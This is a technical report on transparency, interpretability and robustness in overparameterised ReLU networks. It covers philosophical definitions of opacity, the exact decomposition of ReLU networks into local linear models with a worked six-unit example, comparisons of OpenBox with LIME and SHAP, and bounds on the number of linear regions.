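# Transparency, Interpretability and Robustness in Overparameterised Neural Networks

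## What do transparency, interpretability and robustness mean for a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Neural networks can label photographs, play board games and produce text. Anyone with the weights can read every number and repeat every step of the calculation. The common type of network built from ReLU units (explained below) can even be written exactly as a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the input space.

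Such complete access has not brought understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its makers have a complete description of it, including all the weights and elementary operations. Yet "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog", they write, except by pointing to those same weights and operations. Transparency (having a network's full specification) is distinct from interpretability (being able to follow it), and both are distinct from robustness (whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly).

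### Weights, layers and slopes

A neural network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give the sum 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the output is 4. The inputs 0 and 1 give the sum −2, so the output is 0. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer gives the scores, such as one for "cat" and one for "dog", and a ReLU network computes them using only multiplication, addition and comparison with zero.

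Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss. The developers then test the trained network on a test set, a set of examples not used in training.

A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, and often it has more weights than there are training examples. Even a small network can be overparameterised. For example, a network that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels and has one hidden layer of 1,000 units and ten outputs has 795,010 weights and biases, while MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Because an overparameterised network has more weights than it needs, many different settings of those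 weights fit the same data equally well.

The slope of a function is the change in its output per unit of change in its input. Where there are many inputs, the gradient lists the slope for each of them. Gradient descent uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights; robustness depends on the slopes of the output with respect to the input. The Lipschitz constant puts a ceiling on the latter. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of the domain:

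L = max |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖.

For a network whose decision changes when its score crosses zero, the margin m of an input is the distance of its score from zero. No change to the input smaller than m/L can flip the decision. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the model err. In the best-known cases, a change too faint for a person to see makes an image classifier give the wrong label, even though the classifier does well on ordinary test images.

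### One property without the others

The rule "output = 1,000,000 × input" is transparent and interpretable, because anyone can predict what it will do and there is nothing more to know about it. But it is not robust. A change of 0.001 in the input changes the output by 1,000, so the rule would be useless as a measuring instrument.

Real models can also be interpretable without being robust, in a looser sense. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which has reported that it trains its models with logistic regression, a method built on a weighted sum, partly for interpretability. Borrowers can deliberately change some of the inputs. For example, requesting higher credit limits while spending no more than before lowers a borrower's debt ratio and improves their score, without making them better able to repay. This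 resembles an adversarial example but isn't strictly one, because the change to the input need not be small. The model's interpretability did not prevent this manipulation and may well have made it easier.

A robustness figure means little without an accuracy figure. A function that returns "cat" for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and no adversary can change its output, but it is useless. The Lipschitz constant can also mislead on its own. Dividing all of an opaque network's scores by a million reduces the constant by the same factor, but makes the network no easier to understand. Its decisions are also no harder to flip, because the margins shrink by the same factor.

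A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests in which each path ends in a leaf holding the answer. A balanced tree with about a million leaves needs only 20 tests for each prediction, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A person could trace one prediction in a minute or two, but nobody could survey the million paths and say what the tree does in general, even though every test is visible.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, where the rules left out of any short list still carry a lot of information about how to play better. Networks that classify everyday photographs seem more like Go. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images,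 below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not interpret even the compressed networks.

The argument depends on the premise that understanding requires a compact description, which the two authors assert only for the understanding people have achieved so far. It also does not address the difference between behaviour and mechanism. Three rules describe perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but a network with thousands of weights could make the same moves by a quite different method. Research on mechanisms has grown since 2019 under the name of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. According to the paper, most of this research still covers only fragments of that goal.

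### Lipton, Creel and Zerilli on transparency

Philosophers and computer scientists have defined these terms in several inconsistent ways. For Lipton, transparency already implies some understanding of how a model works, and it has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm. One can prove that training converges to a unique solution for linear models, but not for deep networks (those with many layers).

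Lipton holds that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very large linear model or a deep decision tree. Even a readable weight can be misleading: in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Later writers borrowed these terms and changed them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, arranges the three as nested levels, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), algorithmic transparency means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Deep networks lack algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, but any network with published weights arguably has it in this newer sense.

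Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one actual run, including its hardware and data. Without it, engineers may miss errors such as those that arise when cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. In her account of neural networks, someone with the input and the weights could trace thousands of units through the layers to the final label and still lack functional transparency, because they would not know why the network succeeded or how much each unit contributed.

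She also objects to step-by-step tracing as a test of transparency. One path from input to output may be easy to follow in a program that is otherwise impenetrable, for instance when the path leads straight to an error message. The same objection applies to the million-leaf tree, since a reader who follows 20 readable tests learns almost nothing about the other paths.

The third vocabulary comes from Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions*. A system is fathomable if a person can take it in all at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it bit by bit. It is tractable if it is a closed set of operations that a computer can carry out, which is true of every working model. Simple linear regression has all three properties. Long rule lists and random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote or average) are tractable and intelligible. Convolutional networks, the usual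 kind for images, are only tractable, and Zerilli puts human beings in the same class. He borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for such systems, which are formally precise but closed to understanding.

Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, which is a weak point in the scheme. The output of a random forest jumps in steps as the input changes and is not linear in the input at all, so linearity cannot explain why the forest is in the middle class. A ReLU network, by contrast, is exactly linear on each of its pieces.

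Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, draws on Creel and Zerilli and grants that deep networks are fully transparent in a "straightforwardly mathematical sense", since all the weights, perhaps billions of them, are there to inspect and compute with. But people can't interpret the mathematics in terms of the thing the network is about. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, illustrate the problem with the program that Appel and Haken used to prove the Four Colour Theorem in 1977. It checked 1,834 graphs (diagrams of points and lines) and ran for over a month, and no human can check the resulting proof by hand. Duede and Davey still count the program as transparent, because Appel and Haken knew what it was doing at every stage and why. If it were replaced with a neural network trained to label graphs as four-colourable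 or not, an observer might be able to say which graph the network was examining but not how the network was evaluating it. Length is therefore not the only obstacle to transparency, since Appel and Haken's computation was very long but followed a method they could state.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly added the question of who finds a system opaque and in what respect, which the older schemes left in the background. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. Opacity is shallow when only the people affected lack an explanation, as when a bank could find out why its system refused a loan but does not tell the applicant. It is standard when the analysts also lack an explanation, and deep when they could not possibly have one. Publishing the weights reduces secrecy but does not help the analysts understand the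 system. Müller does not distinguish standard from deep opacity very sharply, and it is unsettled which of the two applies to trained networks. Lillicrap and Kording thought it possible that nobody will ever understand a network trained on a complex task, and suggested looking for a proof.

Their advice was to study the learning rules, since those fit on a few pages. Stein and Raidl (2026) weaken the case for that approach in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what patterns the finished function encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how the weights evolve during training. Developers have full access to the training process and still find parts of it surprising. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, and the training data and the feedback in gradient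 descent also make training harder to understand. This is compatible with Duede and Davey's description of the training procedure as transparent, because one can know the update rule perfectly and still be unable to foresee the result of applying it a million times.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability in terms of a model's structure, as how far someone can follow, at least roughly, what happens inside the model to produce an output. They use "explainability" for the link between that structure and scientific knowledge. They liken interpretability to the length of a model's shortest description, which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's compressibility. But they also class proprietary language models as uninterpretable because users have no access to them. This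 conflates access with understanding, since users who were given access to a model might still not understand it.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026) raise a different challenge, from astronomy, in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. They argue that scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque method without interpreting it, provided that other methods independently check its results. This condition matters because a record of correct answers on ordinary inputs does not show that a method is reliable on the inputs an adversary would choose.

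### The terms as used from here on

In this report, transparency means full access to a complete and exact specification of the model: its weights, its operations and the function they produce. This is Duede's mathematical sense, and it is close to Zerilli's tractability plus access to the model file. It is deliberately weaker than what Lipton and Creel mean by the word, because it leaves open whether anyone understands what they have access to. The specification can still be informative. *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites work from 2020 in which simple statistics of the weights predicted how well networks perform, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be perfect) and without running them on any data. Someone could make that prediction without knowing how any of the networks reaches its answers.

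In this report, robustness means that a network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly, even if someone chose the change to cause an error. Philosophers of science, such as Doboszewski and Elder, also use the word for agreement between independent lines of analysis, but this report does not use it in that sense.

Here, interpretability means the degree to which a person can use a description of the model to explain and predict what it does. It depends on the person and the description as well as the model. Two complete, exact descriptions of the same network can therefore differ in interpretability. Similarly, a table of a million products and the rule for multiplying give the same answers, but the rule is much more useful to a reader.

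## How does a ReLU network split into exact linear pieces?

A ReLU unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise, which amounts to multiplying the sum by 1 or by 0. Both are linear operations, so the only nonlinear thing in a ReLU network is the switching of units between on and off. Over any set of inputs where no unit switches, the whole network is a chain of multiplications and additions, and such a chain collapses into a single linear formula. ("Linear" in this literature allows a constant term, which mathematicians would call affine.)

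An input's activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives a closed-form formula for the linear function the network computes under each pattern. One of its test cases is a model of credit risk in home lending.

### From a pattern to a formula

Take a network with two hidden layers. Let x be the column of inputs, W₁ and W₂ the tables of weights going into the hidden layers, and b₁ and b₂ the columns of biases. The output layer has a row of weights w₃ and a bias b₃. The network computes, in order:

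- h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)
- f(x) = w₃h₂ + b₃

Now fix an input and look at which first-layer units are on. Let D₁ be the square matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on, a 0 for each unit that is off, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a column by D₁ keeps the entries of the active units and sets the others to zero, which is exactly the effect of the ReLU. With D₂ defined in the same way for the second layer, the hidden layers become h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁) and h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂). Substituting each line into the next gives

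f(x) = (w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁) x + (w₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + w₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket multiplies out to a row of coefficients, one for each input variable, and the second to a single number. The weights and biases are fixed after training, and D₁ and D₂ depend only on the activation pattern, so every input with the same pattern gets the same coefficients and constant. Together, these form the local linear model for that pattern. Extra hidden layers only add factors to the products.

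The derivation is exact, so the formula and the network give the same output up to rounding error. Within a piece, the coefficients are the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so ordinary deep-learning software can compute them for any chosen input, and there is no need to build the matrices by hand.

When every unit in a layer is off, that layer's D is all zeros, so the coefficients are zero too. The network then gives the same output across the piece. Sudjianto and colleagues call such activation patterns trivial.

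### A network with six hidden units

Their paper includes a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, a first hidden layer of two units (A1 and A2) and a second hidden layer of four (B1 to B4). The example has no output layer, so we add one that computes B1 + B2 + B3 + B4. The table gives each unit's sum before the ReLU, first as a formula and then as its value at two input points.

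| Unit | Sum before the ReLU | At (0, 1) | At (0, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (−x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 0.7071 | 0.2828 |
| A2 | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 0.7071 | 0.2828 |
| B1 | A1 + A2/4 − 0.3 | 0.5839 | 0.0536 |
| B2 | A1/2 + A2/3 − 0.3 | 0.2893 | −0.0643 (off) |
| B3 | A1/3 + A2/2 − 0.3 | 0.2893 | −0.0643 (off) |
| B4 | A1/4 + A2 − 0.3 | 0.5839 | 0.0536 |
| Output | sum of the B units that are on | 1.746 | 0.107 |

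At (0, 1) all six units are on. The weights on A1 add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12, the weights on A2 add up to the same figure, and the four biases add up to −1.2. So the output is (25/12)(A1 + A2) − 1.2. Because A1 and A2 are both on, their sum is 2x₂/√2, or 1.414x₂, and x₁ cancels. The formula for this pattern is therefore

f = 2.946x₂ − 1.2,

which gives 1.746 at x₂ = 1, as in the table.

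At (0, 0.4) units B2 and B3 are off, and D₂ removes their weights and biases. Only B1 and B4 remain. Their weights on A1 add up to 1.25, as do their weights on A2, and their biases add up to −0.6. The formula is now

f = 1.25 × 1.414x₂ − 0.6 = 1.768x₂ − 0.6,

which gives 0.107 at x₂ = 0.4. The formula from (0, 1) would have given −0.022 here, an impossible value, since a sum of ReLU outputs cannot be negative.

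Along the vertical line from (0, 0.4) up to (0, 1), the formula changes at x₂ = 0.509, where B2 and B3 switch on. Both formulas give 0.300 at that point. In any ReLU network, a unit's sum is zero at the moment it switches, so its contribution starts from zero and the output changes slope abruptly but does not jump.

### The shape of a piece

Each entry in an activation pattern is an inequality that places a unit's sum either above zero or not. For a first-layer unit, this inequality is linear in the inputs. For a second-layer unit, it is linear once the first-layer pattern is known, because the first layer is then itself a linear formula. A network with N hidden ReLU units therefore has N linear inequalities for each pattern. Each inequality restricts the inputs to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy all N inequalities form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains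 the straight line between any two of its points.

In the example, the piece that contains (0, 0.4) is a small kite with corners at (0, 0.339), (0.212, 0.467), (0, 0.509) and (−0.212, 0.467). Six inequalities define it, but it has only four sides because the conditions that A1 and A2 be on follow from the other four.

The boundary of a deeper unit can bend. Where A1 and A2 are both on, B1 switches along the line 5x₂ − 3x₁ = 1.697. Where A2 is off, B1 depends on A1 alone and switches along x₂ − x₁ = 0.424. The two lines meet at the boundary of A2. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, describe this as a hierarchy in which each first-layer unit splits the whole space once, while a second-layer unit can split each of the resulting parts differently.

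Six units allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of on and off, but only 22 of them occur:

- With A1 and A2 both on, the boundaries of the four B units are four lines that cross at six points, all inside this part of the input space. They divide it into 11 pieces.
- With only A1 on, everything depends on the size of A1. B1 switches on at 0.3, B2 at 0.6, B3 at 0.9 and B4 at 1.2, which makes 5 pieces.
- With only A2 on, the same thing happens in the opposite order, for another 5.
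- With both off, every B unit receives −0.3 and stays off, which makes 1.

Any value of A1 large enough to switch on B3 also switches on B1 and B2, so no input can have A1 on, A2 off, B1 and B2 off, and B3 and B4 on. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) states the general theorem that every choice of on and off for the units specifies one region by its inequalities, but some of those regions are empty. Two different pieces can also share a formula. In the example, all four B units are off in 4 of the 22 pieces, and the output is zero throughout those 4.

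A ReLU network can also be written as a decision tree, in which each level tests whether one unit is on and each leaf holds a local linear model. Villani and McBurney prove that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for building one. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, so it is more complicated than the single-feature tests in an ordinary tree. The maximum number of branches also doubles with each ReLU unit, and Monke and colleagues report that their method may still have trouble scaling to image tasks.

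### Unwrapping a trained network

Sudjianto and colleagues call the extraction of local linear models from a trained network "unwrapping". The procedure is short:

1. Run every row of the data through the network and record which hidden units are on.
2. Put rows with identical patterns into one group.
3. For each distinct pattern, fill in the 0/1 matrices and multiply through to get the coefficients and the constant.
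4. Store each formula with the rows it applies to.

They built this into a Python package called Aletheia. According to the documentation page *ReLU Neural Network*, the PiML package has since taken over most of Aletheia's functions. A user can print a table with one line for each local linear model, showing how many training rows it covers, the average response of those rows, and how well the model predicts on them and on the whole training set.

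Extracting one formula takes little computation. For the 1,000-unit network described earlier, finding the pattern of one 784-pixel image takes 784,000 multiplications, and computing the coefficients and constants for its ten outputs takes about 7.85 million more. Even if all 60,000 MNIST training images had different patterns, extracting all their formulas would take roughly 520 billion multiplications, which is modest for a modern computer.

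The number of formulas found this way depends on the data. Sudjianto and colleagues distinguish the patterns a network can express from those the training data reach and those the test data reach. Listing every expressible pattern is far harder than unwrapping a dataset. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) describes an exact method that tries each unit in turn as on and as off. After each choice, it uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to check whether any input satisfies all the conditions so far. If none does, the search abandons that branch. In the worst case there are still 2^N patterns to find, and the paper notes that exact counting can be computationally hard even with one hidden layer.

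Unwrapping produces a set of linear models that is equivalent to the network everywhere only if the set covers every expressible pattern. The set that software extracts from training data is exact on the training rows and on any other input that shares a pattern with one of them. If a new input has a pattern that no training row had, the stored list contains no formula for it. The formula can be computed from the weights, but someone who had inspected only the stored list would not have seen it. When Sudjianto and colleagues plotted the pieces of a network trained on points in two concentric rings, large areas of the plot had no extracted formula because no training point fell there.

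### OpenBox and LIME

Two years before Aletheia, *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) used the same decomposition to explain individual predictions. Its method, OpenBox, aims for explanations that are exact, meaning they come from a model mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar inputs get similar explanations. OpenBox finds an input's activation pattern and reports the coefficients of its local linear model, which show how strongly each input feature counts for or against each class. It also reports the coefficients of the non-redundant inequalities that bound the piece, which show why that linear model applies to the input.

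Chu and colleagues also proved the convexity result above for units with any number of linear segments. On a synthetic dataset with two inputs, their network had 22 hidden units and 2²² (about 4.2 million) conceivable patterns, but they found only 266. They attribute the small number to correlation between layers, since the state of a deeper unit depends heavily on the units before it. The impossible patterns in the six-unit example show that this is part of the reason. But OpenBox collects patterns only from training points, so the count also leaves out any piece that contains none of them. Having only two inputs also limits the number of patterns. Four lines can cut a plane into at most 11 regions, so the four units in the first layer could produce at most 11 of their 16 combinations.

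The usual alternative at the time was LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which makes many small changes to an input, runs the model on each altered version and fits a simple model to the results. It doesn't need access to the weights, so it works on almost any model, but its explanation describes the fitted model, which may not match the network.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on small photographs of clothing. One network learned to tell ankle boots from bags and another to tell coats from pullovers, each with only ten hidden units. LIME was too slow to process every test image within 24 hours, so they sampled 600 for each task. OpenBox reproduced the networks' predicted probabilities exactly. LIME's predictions were slightly off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The size of LIME's errors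 is more informative than OpenBox's exact match, which the algebra guarantees and which therefore only confirms that the code works.

To test consistency, they measured the cosine similarity between each image's explanation and its nearest neighbour's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of coefficients point in the same direction. OpenBox scored exactly 1 for about half the images, those whose neighbour gets the same formula, and LIME scored much lower. This result depends on the networks being tiny, because OpenBox guarantees identical explanations only within a piece, and neighbouring images share a piece less often as the number of pieces grows. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the coefficients. In the six-unit example, the inputs (0, 0.50) and (0, 0.52) lie on either side of a boundary, and their coefficients on x₂ are 1.768 and 2.946. The cosine similarity of their explanations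 would be 1, although the second slope is two-thirds steeper than the first.

Chu and colleagues also tested whether the coefficients identify features that affect the output. They set the most heavily weighted pixels of each image to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. On average, it changed more with the pixels OpenBox selected than with those LIME selected. The gap was wider for boots and bags, where most predicted probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1 and barely changed under LIME's small alterations. Some of OpenBox's advantage may therefore come from using the network's raw scores, which keep changing even when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

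Monke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a wider set of methods. They took feature importances directly from their exact trees and compared them with the results of LIME, SHAP and other common techniques. (SHAP divides a prediction among the input features by measuring how the output changes as features are replaced with baseline values.) Those results differed from the exact values, and the differences grew in more complex cases. Where the right answer was known in advance, only the tree-based importances matched it. But they concede that "importance" has more than one reasonable meaning, and that such a comparison may favour whichever meaning the tester prefers. The coefficients of a local linear model describe what happens within one piece, so a method that makes larger changes to the input measures something else and can give different results without being wrong.

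For SHAP, the two questions coincide when every mixture of actual and baseline values lies in the same piece. Villani and McBurney prove that a feature's exact SHAP value is then its local coefficient multiplied by its distance from the baseline. This condition fails in the six-unit network when the input is (0, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0.4). Only x₂ differs, so its SHAP value is the whole change in output, 1.746 − 0.107 = 1.639. The local coefficient gives 2.946 × 0.6 = 1.768, which is too high because the lower part of the path from 0.4 to 1 lies in the kite, where the slope is less steep.

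### Which networks the result covers

The derivation works when each operation is linear once the pattern is known, which is true of many operations besides the ReLU. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small constant, such as 0.01, instead of by zero, so its diagonal matrix holds that constant where a ReLU's would hold 0. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the pattern has to record which sum was largest. Each unit then has one state per sum, and N units with k states each have at most k^N patterns.

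Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, set out the general theory for a large family of networks, including those that process images. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It can be written as a matrix with many repeated entries and zeros, and multiplied as before. Max-pooling shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The pattern records which value was largest, and a matrix of zeros and ones selects it. The tree built by Monke and colleagues uses six pairwise comparisons to find the largest value in a block of four. Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the formula has a sum of matrices where there would otherwise be a single product.

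For an image classifier, the local coefficients of each class have the same size and shape as the image. Balestriero and Baraniuk describe each class's coefficients as a template. The network multiplies the template by the image pixel by pixel, sums the results, and adds a constant to get the score for that class. A linear classifier does the same with one fixed template per class, but a piecewise linear network can use a different set of templates on every piece.

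The result fails for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, because no stretch of their graphs is exactly straight. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a piecewise linear network can approximate a network with smooth activations as closely as desired, but Monke and colleagues warn that this may greatly increase the number of pieces. A smooth function at the very end of a network is not a problem. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but the scores themselves are still exactly linear on each piece.

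The result also fails when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If one part of a network computes 2x and another computes 3x, their product is 6x², which is not linear in x even though no unit has switched. For layers that multiply two outputs together, as some recurrent networks do, Villani and McBurney derive higher-order expressions on each piece instead of linear ones. Softmax attention, which most language models use to combine information from different words, also multiplies input-dependent quantities and takes exponentials, so the theorem does not extend to those models.

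## How many linear pieces does a network have, and what does the number measure?

The six-unit network in the previous section has 22 pieces. A network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of six units also has 22, unless some of its boundary lines are parallel or three of them meet at one point. For a single hidden layer, the number comes from a classical result in geometry. If the layer has n units and the network has d inputs, the n flat boundaries divide the input space into at most

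C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. With n = 6 and d = 2, this gives 1 + 6 + 15 = 22.

Extra layers allow a network to have many more linear pieces. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) used this count to compare deep networks with shallow ones that have the same number of units. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) strengthened its result in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*.

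### The largest possible number

Their proof relies on folding. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two units that compute ReLU(2x) and ReLU(4x − 2). The first output minus the second rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The subtraction needs no extra units, because the next layer's weights can perform it. The inputs x and 1 − x give the same result, as if the interval were folded in the middle. A second layer with the same weights therefore produces a rise and fall in each half, which makes four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number. Ten such layers, with 20 units in all, produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units can produce only 21 on the whole line.

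With several inputs, Montúfar and colleagues divide the units of each layer into equal groups, and each group folds one input. Let the network have d inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, none narrower than d. Then some setting of the weights produces at least

(⌊n₁/d⌋ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋)^d × (C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d))

pieces, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first factor is the number of copies that the folds create, and the second is the number of pieces into which the last layer cuts each copy.

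For two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, the formula gives 16² × 16² × (1 + 32 + 496) = 34,668,544 pieces. A single layer of 96 units has at most 4,657. Doubling either the width or the depth of the three-layer network gives 192 units. Doubling the width to 64 raises the figure about 63 times, to 2.2 billion, while doubling the depth to six layers raises it nearly 17 million times, to about 582 trillion. The figure grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. With the best choice of weights, a network has at least this many pieces. It can't have more than 2^N, the number of conceivable activation patterns of its N hidden units, which is about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96 units.

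These numbers depend on carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues note that the weights need not be exact, because every piece has some volume and therefore survives a small enough change in them. They add that random weights thus have some chance of producing at least as many pieces, though the chance may be very small. The weights do not need high precision either. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima, 2025) proves that the maximum number of pieces also grows exponentially with depth when every weight must be −1, 0 or 1. For a comparable guarantee, the width of these networks must be doubled, and then either that new width must be squared or the depth must be doubled.

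### The typical number

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of pieces over random weights, such as those a network has at the start of training. In a network with one input, a boundary between pieces is a point where some unit's sum crosses zero. For one unit to create many boundaries, its sum must swing up and down many times, and its bias must place zero within the range of most of those swings. Folding uses weights chosen to meet both conditions. With random biases and slopes of moderate size, a unit's sum crosses zero only a few times on a stretch of given length, whichever layer the unit is in. The average number of pieces along a line therefore grows in proportion to the number of units, as Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019).

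For a network with d inputs and N hidden units, where N is at least d, their general bound is

average number of pieces per unit of volume ≤ (T × N)^d / d!

over any large enough cube of inputs. T is a constant that grows when the units' sums change more steeply with the input or when the biases cluster more tightly. Depth appears in the bound only through its effect on T. Hanin and Rolnick also give a rougher argument that the average total over the whole input space should be about N^d/d!, whatever the depth. For the network with three layers of 32 units, this is 96²/2 = 4,608, close to the maximum for a single layer of 96 and about 7,500 times below the number that folding can reach.

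Training could change this, since the theorem does not prevent T from growing as the weights change. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted pieces while training small networks on MNIST, using two-dimensional planes through the input space that each contained the origin and two training images. The counts started near N²/2, dipped slightly and recovered over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then trained a 96-unit network to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task that should benefit from many pieces. The count rose with the amount of memorisation but stayed within a small multiple of its starting value, and training failed at the largest amount. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that shallow networks have slightly more pieces than deep ones.

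The number is small only relative to the maximum, and only when there are few inputs, because the number of inputs is the exponent in the bound. For the network from the first section, with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the single-layer formula gives almost exactly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10³⁰¹, if the boundaries have no special alignment. The 60,000 MNIST training images can lie in at most 60,000 of them. Hanin and Rolnick's result means that extra depth typically adds few pieces beyond what the same units would produce in one layer, but there can still be far too many pieces to list.

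### Why researchers count pieces

Montúfar and colleagues treated the maximum number of linear pieces as a measure of a network's flexibility. They illustrated this with two classifiers, each with 20 hidden units, trained to learn the same curved boundary. The classifier with two layers of ten units followed the curve more accurately, and with more straight segments, than the classifier with a single layer. Nakahara and colleagues made the same point with the simplest case, a function with only one piece, which cannot follow a curve.

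*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of linear pieces a network can have along a straight line through the input space. Each unit in a layer can cut each existing piece at most once, so a layer of n units multiplies the number of pieces by at most n + 1. Three layers of 32 units can therefore create at most 33³ = 35,937 pieces along a line, and no such network can exactly match a target that needs more.

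In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training needed far more hidden units than the theorem requires. They trained three-layer networks on functions of one input with a known number of pieces, and counted a run as successful if the error stayed within 0.02 at every point of a fine grid. For a target with 16 pieces, the theorem requires at least 5 hidden units, but the smallest network that succeeded had 144. No network, including the largest with 192 units, succeeded on targets with 24 or 32 pieces.

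Although a function with few linear pieces must be simple, one with many may be simple too. For example, a thousand pieces whose slopes all lie between 2.00 and 2.01 would look like one straight line on a graph. The number of pieces is a good measure of complexity only if the formulas on different pieces differ substantially.

### Measuring how much the function bends

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested that assumption on image classifiers. Exact counting was too expensive for networks of that size. The usual shortcut was to check the activation pattern at evenly spaced points along a line, but this misses any piece that fits between two points. They developed an algorithm that goes from one boundary to the next:

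1. Start at an image, choose a direction and find the activation pattern.
2. Within the current piece, every unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line. Use that rate to calculate how far away each unit's next switch is.
3. Take the shortest of these distances, which gives the edge of the piece.
4. Cross the edge, find the new pattern and repeat until the end of the line.

The algorithm always moves at least a millionth of a unit so that it cannot get stuck on a boundary. About 2% of the pieces it found were no longer than that, so it could have missed a few.

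Because the algorithm gives the length and formula of each piece, Gamba and colleagues could also measure how far the network's output departs from a straight line. For a path between two inputs, let a(x) be the function that changes at a constant rate from the network's output at one end to its output at the other. The absolute deviation is the area between the two graphs:

D = ∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx, taken along the path.

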